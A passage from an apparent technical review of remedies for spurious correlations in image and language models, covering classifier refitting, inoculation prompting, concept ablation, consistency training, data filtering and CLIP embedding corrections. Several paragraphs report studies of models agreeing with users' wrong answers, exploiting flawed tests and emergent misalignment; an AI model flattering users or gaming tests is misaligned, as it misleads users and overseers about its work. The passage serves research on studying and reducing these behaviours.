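| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |
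| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |

Project-Probe-Aggregate's average accuracy is 2.6 to 5.2 points lower than the ordinary linear classifier's. Its ResNet-50 version trains 4,096 parameters (four groups times 1,024 numbers in each embedding), or 0.016% of the 25.6 million that the paper reports for the model. The adapter trains 263,424, or about 1%. Neither method uses group labels in training, but both use them to choose settings. True group labels would raise Project-Probe-Aggregate's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 84.3% to 86.8%.

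The size of the gain over zero-shot classification is less reliable. Zhu and colleagues report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 54.2% on Waterbirds for the ResNet-50 model, while Zhang and Ré report 36.6%. Zhang and Ré's most quoted improvement, 56 points, comes from Living-17, which has no spurious attribute. An adapter with ordinary training reached 70.7% on that dataset, compared with 62.0% for the contrastive method. The contrastive method is most useful when the training data are skewed.

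The table also adds to the evidence on scale. On the hardest Waterbirds group, the larger ViT-L/14 does worse than the ResNet-50 in zero-shot classification but better with either remedy. Its embeddings evidently contain more information about the bird than the ResNet-50's, but zero-shot classification doesn't make use of it when it compares them with two short descriptions.

### What a new classifier leaves unchanged

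These results are the strongest objection to the claim that the standard remedies don't carry over. Last-layer retraining was developed for labelled datasets, and closely related methods work on CLIP with very little compute and without its pretraining data. The birdwatcher and the conservation officer also don't need to agree on which features are spurious, because each can fit a classifier to the same embeddings and treat the other's core feature as spurious.

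However, CLIP itself doesn't change, so anyone who uses it zero-shot, searches for pictures by caption or connects its image network to a language model still works with the old embeddings. Each new task also needs its own labelled examples, which zero-shot classification was supposed to make unnecessary. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that their correction doesn't improve the pretrained embeddings for other tasks, and neither does any other method in this group.

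Open-ended generation has no real counterpart to the new classifier. A language model's last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, at every position and for every task. With embeddings of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this layer has about a billion weights. Refitting it on balanced questions about birthplaces would also change how likely the model is to write "Moscow" in a travel guide or a history essay.

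A more basic difficulty with facts is that the input may not contain the answer. A photograph of a waterbird on land shows the bird, so a good network can extract the core feature from it, but a question about where an obscure person with a Russian surname was born doesn't contain the birthplace. If the model never learned the birthplace, a new layer can't decode it from the embeddings, and the best answer the model can give is "I don't know."

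Models that score text are an exception. A reward model, which developers use to judge answers during fine-tuning, usually turns the final embedding into a single number. Developers could refit that last step on pairs of answers balanced by length, much as Kirichenko and colleagues refit the last layer of an image classifier on bird photos balanced by background.

### Whether pretrained biases survive fine-tuning

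Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a shortcut learned in pretraining, although it changes the shared model and so could in principle remove it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that biases of a pretrained image network can persist after fine-tuning, even when the new dataset has been cleared of them.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion for language models. Reducing a pretrained model's social biases before fine-tuning it on two classification tasks did little to make the resulting classifiers less discriminatory. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained differences in how the classifiers treated social groups better than the pretrained model's biases did. Pretraining still mattered, because simply changing how often certain words occurred together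 in the fine-tuning data had little effect on a pretrained model.

The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning mostly changes how much a model relies on features it already has. A biased fine-tuning set can then bring back a suppressed shortcut, while a balanced one may leave an old shortcut in place if nothing in the data penalises it. Izmailov and colleagues' measurements support this reading. A linear classifier could still recover the background from the features of a network trained on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. On CelebA, many networks' features became less informative about recorded gender, but on Waterbirds and the satellite images the features did not change consistently.

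Pretraining on broad data doesn't protect a model from new shortcuts either. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024) explain that a model may fail in new conditions because it can't extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs or because it learned a bias from its training data. They find that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps with the first but not the second. They also show that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the bias can produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large and varied one with it. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' success with a few hundred balanced images, and it means that careful curation is practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining.

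### Fine-tuning with a description of the shortcut

Sometimes a developer knows that the fine-tuning data contain a spurious correlation but can't balance the data, for instance because examples that would break the correlation don't exist. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model to use the shortcut during training and leaving the instruction out afterwards.

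They tested this on restaurant reviews that the model had to score from 0 to 4. Each review was tagged with the topics it mentioned, such as food or ambiance. For the training set, they kept reviews that mentioned ambiance only if the score was 3 or 4, and all other reviews only if the score was 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this pattern. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight language model, with an extra sentence in every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

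Without such a sentence, the model learned the shortcut and lost accuracy on the reversed test. The best sentence recovered most of the loss, on average over at least ten training runs. Specific descriptions worked better than vague ones, and sentences about the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than correct ones. Telling the model at test time that any review could have any score made little difference by itself. The method also worked when food was the spurious topic and the reviews had no tags.

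The instruction probably leaves the model less to learn about the shortcut. Suppose a lukewarm review mentions ambiance and has a score of 3, and the model initially gives a probability of 0.6 to a high score. Training can raise this probability by making the model treat ambiance as a good sign. If the instruction already raises it to 0.95, there is much less pressure to change the parameters in that way. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction made the original model use the shortcut, the better it worked in training, with a correlation of 0.90.

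The model can still use the shortcut, and it relied on ambiance more than before when a test prompt included an instruction to do so. The wording can also matter. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Preliminary results for two other tasks suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning.

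Concept ablation fine-tuning works on the model's internal features instead. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, first use interpretability tools to find directions in the model's internal states that correspond to unwanted concepts. If $V$ holds these directions as perpendicular columns of length one, the method replaces each internal state $h$ during fine-tuning with

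$$h-VV^\top h,$$

which removes the concepts while the model learns the new task. Project-Probe-Aggregate uses the same operation for the opposite purpose, since it removes the core feature to expose the shortcut.

Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on three fine-tuning tasks. One involved emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Removing the relevant directions cut the number of misaligned answers by a factor of ten without hurting performance on the training task.

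Neither method needs group labels or new examples. Inoculation prompting needs a sentence that describes the shortcut, and concept ablation needs access to the weights and someone to recognise the shortcut among the model's internal directions. This is far less work than sorting a dataset into groups, but neither method stops a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Both methods target what a model learns from the fine-tuning data. The restaurant experiment doesn't show whether an instruction could weaken an association the model had already learned from the web.

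### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training seems to avoid the need to name the shortcut. It rewards a model for giving similar answers to related inputs, or for matching its own best answers, and mostly needs no human labels. If shortcuts make a model's answers depend on accidental details, training for consistency might reduce that dependence.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to misbehave in a known way, then measured whether consistency training made the behaviour more or less common. The methods had almost no systematic effect on one of the four behaviours, the ambiance shortcut in restaurant reviews.

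The results for flattery are more worrying, because the flattery in this experiment is also a shortcut. The models were trained on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. The user was always right, so a model could do well by always agreeing. At test time the user was wrong. All seven methods usually made the models agree with wrong answers more often. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of training runs reduced this behaviour. By contrast, the methods generally reduced emergent misalignment and the exploitation of flawed tests.

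Selection can reinforce a shortcut. Several consistency methods sample a few answers, keep the one with the highest score and train the model on it. Suppose half of a model's answers use a shortcut, and these always score higher than the others because the model is more confident in them. The probability that at least one of three samples uses the shortcut is $1-0.5^3=0.875$, so the shortcut produces 87.5% of the answers in the training data instead of 50%. Africa and Mani prove more generally that selecting the highest-scoring answer makes a behaviour more common if higher scores go with more of it, and less common if they go with less. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that language models are more confident when names often appear together, which suggests that selection could reinforce factual shortcuts.

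In most of Africa and Mani's experiments, however, the scores had little to do with the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning a model on its own unselected answers accounted for much of the improvement on the less stable problems, while selecting or revising answers contributed to the increase in flattery. A developer who only checks whether shortcut answers get higher scores would miss much of what consistency training does to a model.

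## Data filtering: removing examples before training

Refitting and fine-tuning start from a model that has already learned shortcuts. Data filtering is meant to prevent shortcuts by removing some examples before training. The rule for removing an example may be based on forbidden words, a classifier's score, or an estimate of how the example affects the trained model.

Filtering has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two ways of removing the influence of examples with a spurious pattern from a network that had already learned it. One continued training without those examples for 70 passes, as many as in the original training. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before. Someone who downloads a finished model is therefore too late to filter its pretraining data, even if those data are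 public.

A typical filter evaluates each example separately, so it treats two identical examples the same way. Balancing, as in the M4 algorithm, takes the rest of the collection into account.

### Content and correlation

Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous wherever they appear, so a filter can find them by checking one page at a time. A correlation, however, is a property of the whole dataset. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, illustrate shortcuts with cows on green backgrounds, an example they credit to Arjovsky and colleagues (2019). No single picture of a cow on grass is a problem, but the shortcut arises because such pictures are common and pictures of cows elsewhere are rare.

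Suppose a collection has 2,000 pictures:

| | On grass | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 900 | 100 |
| Other animals | 100 | 900 |

A model that uses only the grass to classify animals is right 90% of the time. If a filter removes every picture of a cow on grass, the remaining 100 cows are all off grass, and grass becomes a perfect sign that the animal is not a cow. If the filter removes every picture with grass, the link between grass and cows disappears, but the model learns nothing about grass, which makes it less useful for finding meadows.

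To break the link without these side effects, the rule has to drop some examples of cows on grass and keep others just like them. How many it drops depends on the other three numbers in the table. This makes filtering a form of balancing in which each example gets a weight of zero or one.

It also wastes a lot of data. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of cows left on grass and elsewhere, and $c$ and $d$ the same numbers for other animals. The link is gone when grass is equally common for both kinds of animal:

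$$\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{c}{c+d},\qquad\text{or}\qquad ad=bc.$$

If cows and other animals also have to stay equally common, no cell can hold more than 100 pictures, which leaves 400 of the 2,000. Without that condition, one could keep 900, 100, 100 and 11 pictures in the four cells, or 1,111 in all. But 90% of those would show cows, so a model could be right 90% of the time by always answering "cow".

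Filtering leaves far fewer examples when there are more shortcuts. If a second attribute matches the class as often as the first and independently of it, and every combination has to be equally common, only 80 pictures remain. With a third such attribute, only 16 remain.

Text has the same problem. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, describes a model that reads "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and answers that the sentence describes him as the company's founder, when it describes him as a visitor. The model presumably learned this association from thousands of pages that correctly say he founded Microsoft. Filtering out those pages would also remove that fact from the training data.

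### Dropping the hardest examples

Mulchandani and Kim found a way around part of this difficulty: a filter can weaken a shortcut without breaking the correlation. They first measured how hard each training image was by training a network briefly and computing

$$\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2,$$

where $p(x)$ contains the network's probabilities for the classes and $y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, the score is 0.14 for an image that the network classifies correctly with 90% confidence and 1.27 for one that it gets wrong with the same confidence.

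They then added a coloured line to 100 images of one class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. These were 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. When the line was in the 100 easiest images, the trained network almost never used it. When it was in the 100 hardest, the network misclassified nearly all test images from another class if they had the line.

They repeated the experiment with sentence pairs from MultiNLI. They removed all examples with negation words and then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2% when it was added to the easiest examples, and 1.0% when it was added to the hardest.

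A likely explanation is that the network can lower its loss on an easy image by recognising the object, so it gains little from the line. On a hard image, the line may be the only feature that helps. In the experiment with easy images, the network relied on the line at first but not later in training.

This led to a simple filter that drops the same share of the hardest examples from each class. Mulchandani and Kim tested it on faces from CelebA, where the task was to predict the recorded gender. In the training data, half of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. Dropping a small share of the hardest images in each class made the network much better at recognising women with glasses, with little loss of overall accuracy. The filter needed no information about who wore glasses. Everyone with glasses in the filtered data was still a man, so the correlation remained, but the network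 relied on it less.

The filter also reduced how often a network mistook dog sleds for skis, two classes whose pictures share snow, trees and hills. But it works only when examples with the spurious feature are spread evenly between easy and hard. On Waterbirds, the background makes most images easy to classify, and the hardest images are those whose background doesn't match the bird.

For instance, a filter that deleted the images that Just Train Twice's first model misclassified would leave only seven waterbirds on land and raise the share of waterbirds on water from 95% to 99%. Just Train Twice instead gives these images extra weight. The right treatment depends on how strong the shortcut is, and a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't easily tell which to use.

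For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and dropped hard examples only from the groups that fit the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. They call both results state of the art, but Group DRO scores higher on MultiNLI in their table, at 77.7%. They also leave out Kirichenko and colleagues' better result on Waterbirds, because that method used separate balanced data.

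The method would take little extra compute in pretraining. Training a 280-million-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and then scoring every token would take about 0.5% of the compute of the 70-billion-parameter run described earlier. As with giving extra weight to slowly learned examples, the problem is that a hard web page may be either faulty or rare and valuable, and this filter would drop both kinds.

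### Dropping examples by their effect on the model

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's predictions. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) use it to find the examples that most reduce accuracy on the worst groups. They assume that effects add up. If a network trains on the subset $D$ of the data, its confidence in the right answer for a validation example $z$ is approximately

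$$\sum_{i\in D}\tau(z)_i,$$

where $\tau(z)_i$ is the contribution of training example $i$. Their method, D3M, has four steps:

1. Estimate $\tau(z)_i$ for every training example and every validation example. The estimate compares gradients, which show how each example would change the network's parameters.
2. Average these numbers within each validation group $g$ to get $\tau(g)_i$.
3. Combine the groups, giving more weight to those with a high loss $\ell_g$:

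$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}.$$

4. Drop every training example with a negative $A_i$ and train again.

For example, suppose there are two groups with losses of 1.2 and 0.2, which give them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A training image that contributes −0.02 to the first group and +0.03 to the second has a score of −0.007, so the method drops it, even though it helps the second group more than it harms the first.

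The table gives worst-group accuracy. In CelebA-Age, the task is to classify people as young or old, and the training set has too many young women and old men.

| | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA (blond hair) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Discarding at random until groups are equal | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
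| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Automatic version of D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

Balancing CelebA-Age requires discarding 30,000 of its 50,000 images. D3M discards about 10,000 and gets a better result. It beats random discarding on the other datasets too. On Waterbirds, however, refitting the last layer did slightly better than D3M, at 89.0%.

The automatic version looks for validation examples that depend on different training examples from the rest and treats them as the weak group. Jain and colleagues used it without group labels to find that an ImageNet classifier treated tench (a fish) differently depending on whether a person was in the picture. But on MultiNLI, they inspected the candidate groupings and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation, so that result still depended on somebody knowing the shortcut.

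Many of the images with the lowest scores had wrong labels, and images of young people with grey hair were among the most harmful. Some of the benefit therefore comes from removing examples that would be faulty in any collection, a task well suited to filters.

For the correlation itself, adding up the effects of individual examples is only an approximation. If all 900 pictures of cows on grass were identical, they would have the same score, and D3M would drop all of them or none. It should drop 800, because only 100 are needed. Real pictures differ, so D3M can drop some and keep others, but Jain and colleagues found that their rule tends to remove slightly too many examples.

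The compute required is a serious obstacle in pretraining. Jain and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on half of the data, to estimate the contributions. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would take as much compute as 50 full pretraining runs, or $3.2\times10^{26}$ operations, not counting the gradient computed for every training example. Jain and colleagues point out that any other attribution method could replace theirs, and they cite Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry (2024), who used the same general approach to select pretraining data for language models. Data attribution can therefore guide pretraining, but selecting data for better performance is different from removing a particular shortcut.

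Suppose someone had enough compute to apply D3M to the link between surnames and birthplaces. The validation set would be easy to make, since it needs only questions about people whose surnames suggest the wrong country. But the examples that reduce accuracy on those questions are accurate biographies of people whose surnames suggest the right country. Each would probably have a tiny negative score, and there are millions of them. If the filter removed them all, the model would not learn where those people were born.

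### Filtering facts by co-occurrence

Kang and Choi (2023) filtered facts directly in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*. They studied language models trained on The Pile, a public collection of text, and counted how many of its documents mentioned both the subject of a fact and a possible answer. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google instead of Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

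In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The figure was 95% for facts whose right answer almost never appeared with the subject. A high figure is expected for these facts, because almost any wrong answer would appear with the subject in more documents than the right one.

Kang and Choi then fine-tuned GPT-J on a list of facts, after dropping those whose answers were easiest to guess from co-occurrence. For each relation, such as "was born in", they ranked the facts by

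$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{subject}),$$

estimated from the counts in The Pile, and dropped the top 10%, 30% or 50%. For comparison, they dropped the same number of facts at random.

With half of the facts dropped, the model trained on the filtered list did better than the one trained on the random list on rare facts from the original training list, but worse on common ones. Filtering made almost no difference on facts outside the original list. It helped the model learn more of the rare facts but did not reduce its general reliance on co-occurrence.

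Even the gain on rare facts may come mostly from how the models were compared. The filter kept the rare facts, while random removal dropped about half of them, so the model fine-tuned on filtered data had seen test facts that the other model had not. Consistent with this, dropping more of the common facts brought only marginal further gains on rare ones.

It also makes sense that the benefit would stop at the training list, because a model can't infer one person's birthplace from another's. At most, training on the filtered list could have made the model rely less on co-occurrence, and apparently it did not. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that this is a general weakness of fine-tuning on a small amount of text, because models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact itself.

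Kang and Choi left the pretraining data unchanged, so the original counts still shaped the model. Filtering that data would be much more drastic. In their invented example, Canada appears with Toronto in 246 documents and with Ottawa in 19. Making the two counts equal by removal alone would mean deleting 227 of the Toronto documents, even if none of them contained a false statement about the capital.

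Co-occurrence also often indicates the correct answer. Among the plausible answers for each relation, the one that shared the most documents with the subject was correct about 60% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-J was. A filter that removed every strong association from the pretraining data would therefore remove much true information.

### Filtering a topic out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence that filtering pretraining data can work when the aim is to remove particular content. They wanted language models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons, so they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text, with and without filtering.

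The full filter first uses a keyword search to flag every document that contains at least two terms from a list. A small classifier then selects which flagged documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did about as well as guessing on questions about the removed topic. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of text about the topic, over 10,000 steps, and they remained resistant to relearning it. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. However, the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

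The benchmark itself had a shortcut. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the answer choices alone. Here too, filtering was practical because they could check each question separately.

Removing a topic differs from removing a correlation in how much of the data is involved. Knowledge about biological weapons comes from a small, recognisable part of the data, while the link between surnames and birthplaces comes from nearly every biography.

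Second, O'Brien and colleagues deliberately let their topic filter remove too much, because losing a harmless biology page by mistake matters little. When the aim is to remove a correlation, removing too many examples creates the opposite correlation, as with the cows.

Third, a topic filter is meant to stop a model from learning anything about a topic, whereas removing the grass shortcut should still let the model learn about both cows and grass.

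O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. When two other groups filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not test their hypothesis on shortcuts. A shortcut seems closer to a tendency, because it concerns how a model uses common information. If so, their results give little reason to expect filtering to remove shortcuts.

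### How filters change correlations by accident

Filters can also unintentionally create or strengthen correlations. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that methods for shrinking a dataset to save compute can produce highly biased classifiers. This could happen, for example, when a rule based on difficulty removes almost all of a rare group, as in the Waterbirds calculation.

Keyword lists have a similar effect on text. If pages about one group of people contain listed words more often than pages about another, the filter removes more of them, regardless of their content. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias in content moderation as a known problem of filtering web data, citing Dodge and colleagues (2021), among others. Keyword lists are also imprecise. In the last phase of training, the list alone flagged 9.4% of documents, but the classifier approved nearly half of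 these.

Developers often use a CLIP model to score how well each image matches its caption, then drop the pairs with low scores. If that model has a background shortcut, the filter can pass it on to models trained on the remaining data. Suppose a collection has 900 images of vultures in the sky and 100 of vultures in trees, and a filter keeps only those that CLIP recognises. At CLIP's accuracies on CounterAnimal, about 790 sky images and 42 tree images would remain, raising the sky share from 90% to 95%. Real filters compare an image with its own caption instead of requiring CLIP to pick the right name out of 1,000, so the effect is probably smaller.

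Yet CLIP models trained on heavily filtered data did better on CounterAnimal. Among networks of the same size, accuracy dropped about a third less for those trained on DataComp, which was selected partly with a CLIP-based filter, than for those trained on OpenAI's data. Part of the difference may come from the DataComp models' higher overall accuracy.

Mulchandani and Kim's experiments suggest another explanation. Pictures in which the animal is tiny or blurred often match their captions poorly. The background helps a model most on these pictures, so dropping them could weaken the shortcut even if the filter also removes some pictures of vultures in trees.

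The CounterAnimal scores don't show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers could count how often each animal appears against each background before and after filtering, then train the same network on the filtered data and on a random sample of equal size. If the network trained on the filtered data relied less on backgrounds even though the correlation between animal and background had become stronger, the benefit would have come from removing hard pictures.

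## Post-hoc correction: changing a finished model or its inputs

Most people who use a foundation model had no control over its training data, so they could not filter it. They can still change the model's inputs or what it computes from them. Post-hoc correction covers all such changes that need no further training of the model. This definition excludes adapters and concept ablation fine-tuning because both train parameters.

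The corrections a user can make depend on how much of the model they can access. Anyone who can use the model can rewrite a prompt. Removing a direction from an embedding requires access to the embeddings, which people have if they run CLIP themselves but usually not if they use a chat service. Erasing a concept between two layers or switching off part of the network requires access to the model's internals.

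### Describing the shortcut in the prompt

Telling the model which feature to ignore was unreliable in Setlur and colleagues' tests, and a similar instruction helped little in Wichers and colleagues' tests on restaurant reviews. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) includes a more general instruction, which tells large vision-language models that some features of the image may be spurious and asks them to describe those features, then answer without using them. Nobody has to know the shortcut beforehand, but the instruction can only help with shortcuts that the model recognises.

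CLIP doesn't follow instructions, but its users can write fuller class descriptions. For Waterbirds, they can replace the two class names with four descriptions, such as "waterbird with land background", and assign each image to the class of the closest one. In theory this cancels the effect of the background, because the land in a picture should raise the scores of both land descriptions equally. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, and Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, tested such descriptions as a baseline for their own methods:

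| Worst-group accuracy | Class names only | Spurious attribute added |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 10.4 |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN (another image–text model) | 50.3 | 5.8 |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Skin lesions, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 12.1 |
| Chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 27.6 |
| Satellite images, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 8.8 |

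The first four rows are from Adila and colleagues, and the rest are from Lu and colleagues. Adila and colleagues saw a loss in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that may explain the failures: CLIP gives too much weight to the largest object in an image and the first words of a prompt. The two mentions of land would then not cancel as fully as the theory assumes.

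A better version, PerceptionCLIP, first uses the model to infer the background and then takes it into account when classifying the bird. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for all three CLIP models, for instance from 31.9% to 54.1% with ViT-L/14. On the satellite images, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 18.1% to 12.6%. Its results also depended heavily on how the backgrounds were worded, and with ViT-B/32, three descriptions of the same backgrounds gave 59.8%, 46.2% and 23.4%.

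*SAGE* (2025) presents a method that doesn't need the name of the shortcut. For each image, it tries many templates, such as "a photo of a ...", keeps those for which the class scores differ most, and combines their predictions. But a background can also produce a large difference between the scores, so the method could keep templates whose predictions rely on a shortcut.

Users of language models can put worked examples in the prompt, but these can introduce a new shortcut. Song and colleagues give the case of a prompt in which every example sentence about flowers is positive. The model may then label a sad sentence about flowers as positive too. They report that larger models are often more prone to this, possibly because they learn more from the examples. Changing only the order of the examples can also take a model from near state-of-the-art performance to random guessing. A careful user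 would include a sad sentence about flowers among the examples. This is group balancing on a very small scale, and it again requires knowing the shortcut.

Unlike every remedy discussed so far, retrieved text can supply a fact that the model never learned. A document stating an obscure person's birthplace could make the surname irrelevant. The model still has to use the document, though, and the Bill Gates example shows that a strong association can override the text. If the search finds nothing useful, the user can only rely on detectors of made-up answers, which work worst on errors backed by strong associations.

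### Removing a direction from an embedding

Suppose that one direction in CLIP's embedding space represents the background. If $u$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the dot product $v\cdot u$ measures how much of it an embedding $v$ contains. Subtracting that amount gives

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u)\,u,$$

which contains nothing in the direction $u$, because $v'\cdot u=v\cdot u-v\cdot u=0$.

Suppose each embedding has two coordinates. The first is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. A picture of a waterbird on land has the embedding $v=(-0.8,\,0.6)$. The embeddings of the class descriptions also contain some background information, since captions about waterbirds often mention water. The embedding of "waterbird" is $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and that of "landbird" is $(-0.8,\,-0.6)$.

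1. The score for waterbird is $-0.64+0.36=-0.28$, and the score for landbird is $0.28$. The prediction is landbird, which is wrong.
2. With $u=(1,\,0)$, the background component is $v\cdot u=-0.8$, and subtracting it leaves $v'=(0,\,0.6)$.
3. The scores are now $0.36$ for waterbird and $-0.36$ for landbird, so the prediction is right.

One can also remove the direction from the class descriptions instead of the image. If $P$ is the matrix that removes $u$ and $t$ is a description, then $v\cdot(Pt)=(Pv)\cdot t$, so the scores are the same. Results can differ only if the user then rescales the descriptions to length one. A plain projection therefore largely avoids the problem Lu and colleagues raise, that changing only the text may misalign it with the images. Methods differ more in how they find $u$.

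### RoboShot: asking a language model for the direction

Adila and colleagues have a language model supply the directions. Their method, RoboShot, works as follows on Waterbirds:

1. Ask a language model for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds. It might answer "water background" and "land background".
2. Compute the text embeddings of the two answers, subtract one from the other and scale the result to length one. This is $u$. If there are several pairs of answers, turn their directions into perpendicular ones.
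3. Remove each of these directions from the image embedding.
4. Ask for the true differences, such as the length of the beak, and find their directions in the same way. Add the image's component in each of these directions once more, which doubles it.
5. Classify the result by the closest class description.

The direction doesn't have to be perfect. In the paper's example, a picture of a landbird on water is 0.7 parts water and 0.3 parts landbird. Removing a direction that is 0.9 parts water and 0.1 parts landbird leaves −0.02 parts water and 0.22 parts landbird, which is enough to correct the prediction.

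| Worst group / average accuracy | Waterbirds, zero-shot | Waterbirds, RoboShot | CelebA, zero-shot | CelebA, RoboShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 / 80.7 | 54.4 / 82.0 | 72.7 / 80.1 | 80.5 / 84.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 / 88.7 | 45.2 / 79.9 | 74.3 / 80.6 | 82.6 / 85.5 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 / 72.0 | 41.0 / 50.9 | 77.2 / 81.8 | 83.4 / 86.3 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 / 90.1 | 54.8 / 78.5 | 79.7 / 82.3 | 77.2 / 86.0 |

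Removing the spurious directions usually helped more than boosting the others. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, removal alone gave 50.4% and boosting alone 30.2%.

The abstract reports an average improvement of 15.98% in worst-group accuracy. This can't be the average gain in percentage points over the main results, which is 6.4 across all 25 combinations of model and dataset. Eight of these combinations use language model embeddings to classify text, and their gains were mostly small. On CivilComments and another dataset of hateful comments, the directions came from the datasets' own labels for the groups mentioned, not from a language model.

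RoboShot depends on the quality of the language model's answers. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% with ChatGPT's answers, but 32.4% to 39.9% with those of three weaker models. Adila and colleagues write that RoboShot still beats ordinary zero-shot classification when it uses the weaker models. Their table shows this for Waterbirds, but across four datasets, five of the twelve results with weaker models are worse than zero-shot. Today's language models would presumably give better answers than any of these.

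### Biased prompts: correcting the class descriptions

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, take the directions from prompts that people write. They embed a description of each background, put the embeddings in the columns of a matrix $A$, and remove all of these directions from the class descriptions with

$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

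A few prompts may describe the background badly, so they add a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as a landbird on water and a landbird on land. After correction, the two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ of each pair should be nearly the same. Let $D$ be the average of $(z_i-z_j)(z_i-z_j)^\top$ over all the pairs, and let $\lambda$ set the strength of the calibration. The calibrated matrix is

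$$P_0\,(I+\lambda D)^{-1}.$$

If there is only one pair, and its two embeddings are a distance $d$ apart, the second factor takes the component of a description's embedding along the difference between them and divides it by $1+\lambda d^2$. When $\lambda d^2=9$, a tenth of that component remains. No step uses images or labels.

| Worst group / average accuracy | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
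|---|---|---|---|---|
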